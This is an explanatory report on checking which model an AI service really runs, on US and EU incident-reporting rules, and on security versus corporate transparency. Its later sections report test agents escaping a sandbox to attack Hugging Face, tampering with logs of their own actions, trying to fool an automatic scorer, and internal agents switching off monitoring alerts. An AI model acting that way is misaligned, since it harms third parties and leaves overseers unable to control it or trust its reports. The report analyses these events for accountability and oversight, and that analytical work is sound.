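*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists cost-cutting measures that customers are unlikely to notice. A provider can answer with a smaller or older model when its servers are busy, compress the weights, skip some layers, drop the early part of a long conversation or allow less reasoning. It can also accept a draft model's guesses without checking them, or return a stored answer to a similar question.

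A hospital might test a model on 500 cases and then buy access to it. If the provider later switches to a compressed version, the hospital's results describe a model that its doctors aren't using. A developer's safety tests may likewise provide little information about a version that a reseller has compressed or given different instructions. The seller that Dragos caught adding hidden tokens to prompts had changed the model's input but not its weights.

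Similar test scores don't show that two models are the same. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B to whole-number arithmetic and compared the result with the original on Wikipedia text. The two versions had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Yet two newer Qwen models, converted in much the same way, stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

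Asking the model its name doesn't reliably identify it, because the provider can put the reply in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that output alone is an unreliable guide to which model is answering, even when the answers are good.

### Different answers from the same weights

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Many of the numbers inside a model are sums of thousands of products, and GPU software may divide these sums differently depending on how many requests it processes in a batch. The batch includes other customers' requests, so the same question can get a different answer at a busy time.

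The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to an open Qwen model 1,000 times, with random token selection switched off, and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

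Faults in serving software can do more damage. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler error on Google's AI chips that sometimes made the software choose from the wrong candidate tokens.

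Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. In its account that September, the company said its own tests had missed the problem and its privacy controls had hindered the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Some users suspected Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model, which the company denied. They were right that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from the answers whether the cause was a fault or a substitution.

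### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

The weights of an open model are public, so an auditor can run a trusted copy and send it the same prompts as the service. Suppose the true model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a substitute gives a different answer to 5% of prompts. The chance of seeing at least one difference in *n* prompts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 99% at about 90 prompts. A single difference would prove that something was wrong.

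Random variation makes the test much larger. Suppose the true model gives a different answer on 10% of prompts when asked twice. An honest service will then differ from the trusted copy on 10% of prompts. If the substitute also changes 5% of the answers that would otherwise have matched, it will differ on 14.5%. To keep false alarms and missed substitutions at 1% each, the auditor needs about

n = [2.33 × (√(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.145 × 0.855)) / 0.045]² ≈ 1,140

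prompts, where 0.045 is the gap between the two rates and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% in one tail. That is nearly 13 times as many prompts, and the auditor also has to know the true model's 10% rate in advance.

Most services choose tokens partly at random, so two long answers are almost never identical. Auditors therefore ask whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. They collected several answers to each prompt from the service and from the trusted copy, and counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. The measure is

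agreement within set A + agreement within set B − 2 × agreement between A and B

An outsider can compare a set of answers from a service with a set from the original model. The test adds the rates of agreement within each set and subtracts twice the rate between the sets. If answers agree at 60% of positions within each set but only 50% between the sets, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If the two distributions are the same, the result should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 had a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. The test couldn't show whether a provider had swapped the model, compressed it or made a mistake.

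A provider can also substitute another model for only a share *ρ* of requests. The measure then shrinks to *ρ*² times its full value, so at 10% substitution the signal is only 1% as strong. Cai and colleagues compared several detection methods in 2025, including against providers that substitute at random. Tests on text detected substitution under some tactics but missed it under others. Comparing token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but only when the service reported them.

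### Allowing for honest differences

An honest provider may use settings that the auditor doesn't know about. The most important is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Others make repetition less likely. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *API-TAIL* that such settings shift all of a service's answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that look odd for the claimed model.

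Their test runs each answer through a trusted copy and finds the probability the copy gives to each token. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. The answer's score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(variance of surprise)

where the expected surprise and the variance are what the copy's own token choices would produce. The test picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which absorbs most of the honest differences. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In audits of 200 answers, the researchers flagged a service if it had more than five to eight such answers, with the exact limit depending on the model and the length of the answers.

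The researchers first checked 26 apparently honest services running two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for most of them and 6.9% for the worst. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the true one. They haven't reported catching a real provider substituting a model. The table shows how often 200 ordinary requests exposed a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B.

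| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model in two deployments, so how a provider serves a substitute can hide it almost completely. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's test to allow for the same range of honest settings, it never detected the main substitutes at 10%.

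Compression is also hard to detect. The test flagged services that openly used weights compressed to four bits each in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers and in 0% to 53% of audits with longer ones. It was much more sensitive to hidden instructions. One service that adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, even though it may have been running the right model.

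The auditor has to decide which settings an honest provider may use. The developer's own service for Qwen3.8-27B would have failed 27% of audits with short answers if the researchers hadn't allowed for settings that discourage repetition. But allowing more settings may make it easier for a substitute model to pass.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, but it requires access to the model's weights. For a closed model, a customer can only compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, or today's answers with last month's. Such a comparison can show that two sources differ, but not that either is running the advertised model. Technical traces sometimes help. Miller mentions a security researcher, KTibow, who investigates which provider actually supplies the models that other services resell.

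### Attestations that pass with the wrong model

Hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, does not by itself prove which model is answering. Serving software such as vLLM can load any of thousands of models, so the measurement of the program may be correct while the weights are wrong.

*Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* (Kang et al., 2026) audited six attested inference systems and sorted their recurring failures into nine classes. In one class, verification could succeed even though the model wasn't the one the user had approved. In another, verification didn't cover the settings used to generate the answer. In a third, there was no evidence that the CPU and the GPU had taken part in the same inference, so a dishonest provider could show a genuine attestation from one GPU while another did the work. The TEE.fail researchers had similarly presented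 an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

Software inside the trusted execution environment can include a hash of the model and the settings in the attestation. The customer's app must then compare the hash with the one for the approved model. The app also needs proof that both chips are working on the same request.

Most customers can't perform these checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock offered attested inference through its API. Miller estimates that the providers using trusted execution environments carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Song adds that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic has used to run Claude.

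### Repeating the calculation

An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the finished answer can also repeat the computation on a trusted copy of the model. The copy can process all the tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. In a method called TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the auditor checks whether a trusted copy produces similar values. The match can only be approximate because of rounding.

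If the provider also reveals the seed (the number that determined the random choices), the auditor can check whether the true model would have chosen the same tokens. But a customer of a closed service has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt, so only the provider or someone it trusts could run this check.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a GPU says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

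A(Br) = Cr

If *C* is wrong, this test detects the error at least half the time. With *n* = 5,000, computing the full product by the standard method takes 125 billion multiplications, and one test takes at most 75 million. Twenty tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error and still take over 80 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called VeriAttn. A processor with a trusted execution environment checks the work of an ordinary, untrusted GPU. The researchers had to adapt the test because, with rounded numbers, the two sides rarely match exactly. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn began answering 6,000-token prompts 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier method that did more of the work on the processor.

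VeriAttn works with any GPU, which would help small providers with older hardware. The customer still has to trust the Intel processor, and researchers have attacked processors of this kind by connecting a device to their memory.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, it expresses the model's calculation as a huge collection of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. As in the test of *C*, random checks make a false calculation extremely unlikely to pass. The customer can check the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without needing the weights.

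Such a proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct result. Ordinary rounding doesn't guarantee this, so Solberg converted the models to whole-number arithmetic. The provider has to serve the converted model, because a proof about that version doesn't apply to answers from the original.

On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model, and cost 6.4 cents for a request of this size. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, so a closed model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open models.

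FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the weights secret. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token. According to Solberg, its proofs are about 19 megabytes, and one H100 GPU can prove 24 passages of 1,024 tokens in under four minutes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

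By default, FlashProve checks only the single most likely token to follow a given passage. An optional mode checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random token choices, and an answer that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

Customers may not need a proof for every answer and could request proofs for a random sample instead. If another model wrote 5% of the answers, a sample of 90 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The provider couldn't prove that answer unless the committed model would have given the same one. The check works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the customer will choose. At Sable's price, 90 proofs of 4,096 tokens cost less than $6.

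Song's FlashProve-Next randomly samples the calculation inside a single answer and lets the provider keep its ordinary serving software. The provider records intermediate values as the model runs and later proves the sampled parts. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. With half the work wrong and 105 samples, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that retried the proof 2⁶⁴ times to find a sample that missed the errors would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success.

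Under these default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work wrong. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples (2,073 instead of three sets of 105). Even then, a provider could change a few words in a long answer and still pass.

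Checks based on weaker assumptions can be much faster. An older cryptographic system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one inference with Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. The customer checks them in 12 milliseconds. The check's security depends partly on how clearly models can be told apart by their internal values, some of which the customer sees.

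| Check | What the checker needs | What the provider must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Mei and colleagues) | The weights | Nothing | Under 16 cents in fees and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes per audit |
| Repeating the calculation | The weights, the full prompt and, for an exact check, the seed | Reveal the hidden prompt and the seed | About one pass through the model per answer |
| Hardware attestation | Hashes of the approved software and weights | Use confidential hardware | About 1% to 3% of speed, if well configured |
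| Sable | A commitment to the weights | Serve a converted open model | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| FlashProve | A commitment to the weights | Serve a converted model, which can stay secret | 70 to 95 times the computing time |

A commitment shows that the provider is still using the same weights, but not whether the model is any good or which tests it has passed. The hospital would need whoever tested the model to publish the commitment alongside the results, so that it could check that its doctors' answers come from the model that was tested.

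## What must companies report about their security, and what may they withhold?

California's frontier AI law requires a developer to report the theft of its model weights only if someone dies or is injured. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report such a theft within five days. The new AI laws mostly leave leaks of customers' prompts to ordinary data-breach law, which covers only some of those leaks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, and the public first heard about it from the victim.

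### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

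Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
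- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

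The public can't read these reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. So few companies train models of this size that the summary may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect "unreleased model weights". Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The required contents don't include how they protect customers' prompts.

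A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer makes the first decision about what to remove. An outsider who suspects that a company has cited cybersecurity to hide an embarrassing weakness has only the company's description of the redactions to judge by.

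A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that has lost its weights may therefore be free to keep quiet about it, but would take a legal risk by continuing to assure the public that the weights were safe.

### New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

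Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and to protect the model and the machines it runs on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

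| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Companies that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions; combined incident data from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents | The state, 72 hours | Safety frameworks |
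| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No incident reports as a rule |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | The same authorities, 2 to 15 days | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |

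Signatories to the EU code may omit from their public summaries anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. This exception is about as broad as California's.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California law and takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers starting in 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

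The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. Neither deadline covers telling the public when something has gone wrong.

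### Who falls below the thresholds

Most of the companies that leaked prompts in 2026 run models that others trained. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the required computing power to train a model. An inference provider that hosts open models therefore has no duties under the law, even if it handles billions of prompts a day. Its revenue doesn't matter, because the $500 million threshold only separates large frontier developers from smaller ones. A gateway or a reseller with a server at home is outside the law for the same reason.

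Developers of smaller models are outside it too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token. Training a model that uses that many parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 17 billion × 20 trillion = 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of California's threshold and a fifth of the EU's.

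The thresholds make some sense for a law about catastrophes, since the most capable models tend to need the most computing power. They are a poor measure of how much private text a company holds, but California's legislators weren't trying to regulate that.

### Stolen weights

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already meet that definition. If the thief uses the model to poison someone months later, the theft becomes reportable. But the developer has to discover that its model was involved, which will be difficult if the thief runs the copy in private.

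The legislators narrowed the definition on purpose. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". One possible argument for this is that it spares the state many reports about minor intrusions. But the state may then hear about a theft only after police and intelligence agencies have lost their best chance to limit the damage.

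New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. It would have required companies to report a theft of weights if the theft provided evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so companies may no longer have to report a theft that caused no apparent harm.

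The EU code explicitly lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning about it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention stolen weights. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that it has nothing to report until the theft causes such harm.

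### Leaked prompts

Ordinary data-breach law applies to companies of any size and depends on whose information leaked. In California, a business must notify residents when someone acquires certain unencrypted personal information about them without authorisation, such as a name together with either medical information or a bank account number and its access code. A username or email address with its password also counts. Since January 2026, the business has had 30 days to notify them, with some exceptions. If it must notify more than 500 residents, it must also send a sample of the notice to the attorney general.

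These definitions fit prompts badly. A question about a blood test counts as personal information if the stolen file also contains the person's name, but may not otherwise. A company's source code, an unpublished proof or a cloud access key like the one Dragos planted doesn't count, though losing it can do far more harm than losing a name. Business customers have to rely on their contracts to cover such losses.

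The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so it would apply to most chats linked to an account. The company responsible for the data must notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk is high.

Under both systems, a provider that processes data for another business notifies that business, which then notifies its own customers or users. This is roughly what happened when Fireworks told Notion about the stolen chat transcripts. The process fails if a gateway has secretly passed a prompt to a reseller, because the reseller may not know whose prompt it was and the customer doesn't know the reseller exists.

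Before it has to report, a company must also believe that real people's data were taken. Dragos could prove only the theft of its own planted secrets, and a provider with poor logs might say it had no evidence that intruders took anything else. Better logs would make this excuse harder to use and give a company more to report.

When a breach becomes public, customers can sue. In December 2025, a California resident brought a class action against OpenAI and Mixpanel, a company whose systems held data about OpenAI's users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that in November hackers obtained names, email addresses, locations and other account details. The plaintiff relies on California law and on an implied contract to keep users' data private. The stolen data didn't include prompts, but someone whose chats leaked could try similar claims.

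### A side channel that researchers find

SB 53 doesn't require a company to report research showing that encrypted traffic reveals what people ask its AI system, since nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped its developer's control. Data-breach laws don't clearly apply either, because the researchers didn't break into anything and obtained only their own test data. These laws still wouldn't clearly apply if a government used the same method on real users, because it would be inferring the topic of a conversation rather than copying stored records. The provider would also probably never notice.

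So disclosure depends on the researchers and on each provider's goodwill. Several providers never replied when Microsoft's researchers told them about Whisper Leak, and none of the AI rules above would clearly have required them to warn their users.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed some of the models' safeguards for the test. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

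International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got full control of at least one machine. They also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI has said that the incident didn't affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. In an update to its first post on the incident, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other companies' services.

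| Date in 2026 | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message system and going online without permission | August |
| 27 June | An alert flagged related activity, and OpenAI let the test continue | 26 August |
| 8 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | 16 July |
| 19 and 20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible | 21 July |
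| By November | OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing | 16 November |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, without identifying whose it was. Hugging Face had missed the attack for about a week, but it went public one day after finding the evidence, which is fast by the standards of corporate security. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI, a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its own data was safe. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI then learned that it was responsible for the attack.

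The details took longer to come out. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no publication date, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a detailed account, while OpenAI had added nine bullet points to its first post. On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August.

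OpenAI's 37-page report appeared two days after that, with a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said that its models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had given the researchers transcripts from about 1,300 agents but had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and June. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions that its staff had given the agents.

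### Did the law require a report?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was killed or injured and the models were undergoing a safety evaluation. That is probably right for the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is less clear, because it doesn't require an injury and the exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

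METR and Redwood found that agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that this was deception meant to evade the developer's monitoring, and that an unsupervised attack on another company showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, which is less serious than evading its security team. The words "materially increased" leave plenty of room for disagreement.

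An event that OpenAI disclosed in October may fit better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that agents the company was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. These agents were doing work for the company, so the exception for evaluations may not apply to them. If OpenAI filed a report on either event, the public has no right to see it.

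The EU code lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days, and OpenAI has signed it. But the AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, also took part, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack under the code may depend on how much each model contributed.

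### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

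Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, or at most about a third. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, because an agent that opened one forbidden web page and a swarm that broke into another company could each count as one incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide this detail and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

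OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI published more about this attack than SB 53 required, but did so after the victim, journalists and several states had started asking questions. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed any failures to contain their models, though others may have had failures they didn't disclose.

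Bonta is seeking a $2,500 penalty per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than a fine.

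## Does stronger security make AI companies less answerable to the public?

Strict security makes an AI company less answerable when it hides what the company's models can do and how its staff use them. Secret weights are less of a problem, because outsiders can judge most of a company's conduct without a copy of its model. The hardest cases involve evidence that would both inform the public and help competitors. In November 2026, an outside evaluator published a report on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluator had found most informative.

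### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, made the argument in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance someone will train one this decade, and he expects the company to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. They could lose control of the system if they made a mistake. Otherwise, they would have enormous power that hardly anyone else knew about.

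*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. It found almost no rules for this period. Like Kokotajlo, it warns that a misaligned system (one with goals its developer didn't intend) could help build its successors, and that a company could gain power unnoticed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars, where the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's internal research model did at Hugging Face.

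Security rules can make this worse. Need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who could notice a problem, and monitoring for leaks may make those people less willing to speak. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of noticing a problem and reporting it. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is almost 100% for 1,000 people but only 26% for 30. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the figure for 30 people falls to 14%, while the figure for 1,000 stays above 99%. Real colleagues aren't independent of one another, since they share managers and assumptions, and 30 specialists may each be far more observant than this. But the two effects do compound, and a small group has less room for silence.

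Companies can also withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive. Outsiders have little way to check such claims, including those used to justify the redactions that California's law allows.

Kokotajlo no longer accepts the usual defence of secrecy about breakthroughs, that an announcement would spur rivals on, because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about breakthroughs even if the American public isn't told, and says that security experts at major AI labs have told him China has probably already got into their systems. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His argument is less convincing for other American companies and developers of open models, which presumably don't spy as well as the Soviet Union did and could learn a lot from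 an announcement.

### What security makes possible

A developer can answer only for a model it controls. Once thieves have copied the weights, its promises about how people may use the model mean very little. Weak security also exposes the public to the developer's own experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environment, so better isolation might have protected other companies. Security standards also require access logs and two-person rules, which leave records that an investigator can use to establish who did what.

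A company can also keep its weights secret while being open about its conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI and the limits of that monitoring. The report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic had previously missed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out other uncomfortable admissions, such as a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures seem unlikely to help anyone steal a model.

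So embarrassment didn't stop Anthropic from publishing these facts. Nobody outside can count the embarrassing facts it may have left out, though.

The strictest rules could also apply only to the few things that need them. Kokotajlo mainly wants people to know that a system exists and what it can do, and a company could announce both without revealing the weights. He could therefore agree with people who want weights kept in shielded rooms. Agreement about research methods is harder, because RAND's strictest measures for protecting them restrict what employees may know and whom they may talk to, and because some evidence about a company's conduct also reveals its methods.

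### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly read material that companies withheld from the public. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Redacted information was important to its conclusions in only a few places, which are marked in the text.

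The October review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

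Someone who read only the public report would therefore probably have overrated one of Anthropic's safeguards. A list of what Anthropic's monitoring misses could help someone evade it, so removing the examples doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to look better. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the public got an unfavourable judgement without the examples behind it.

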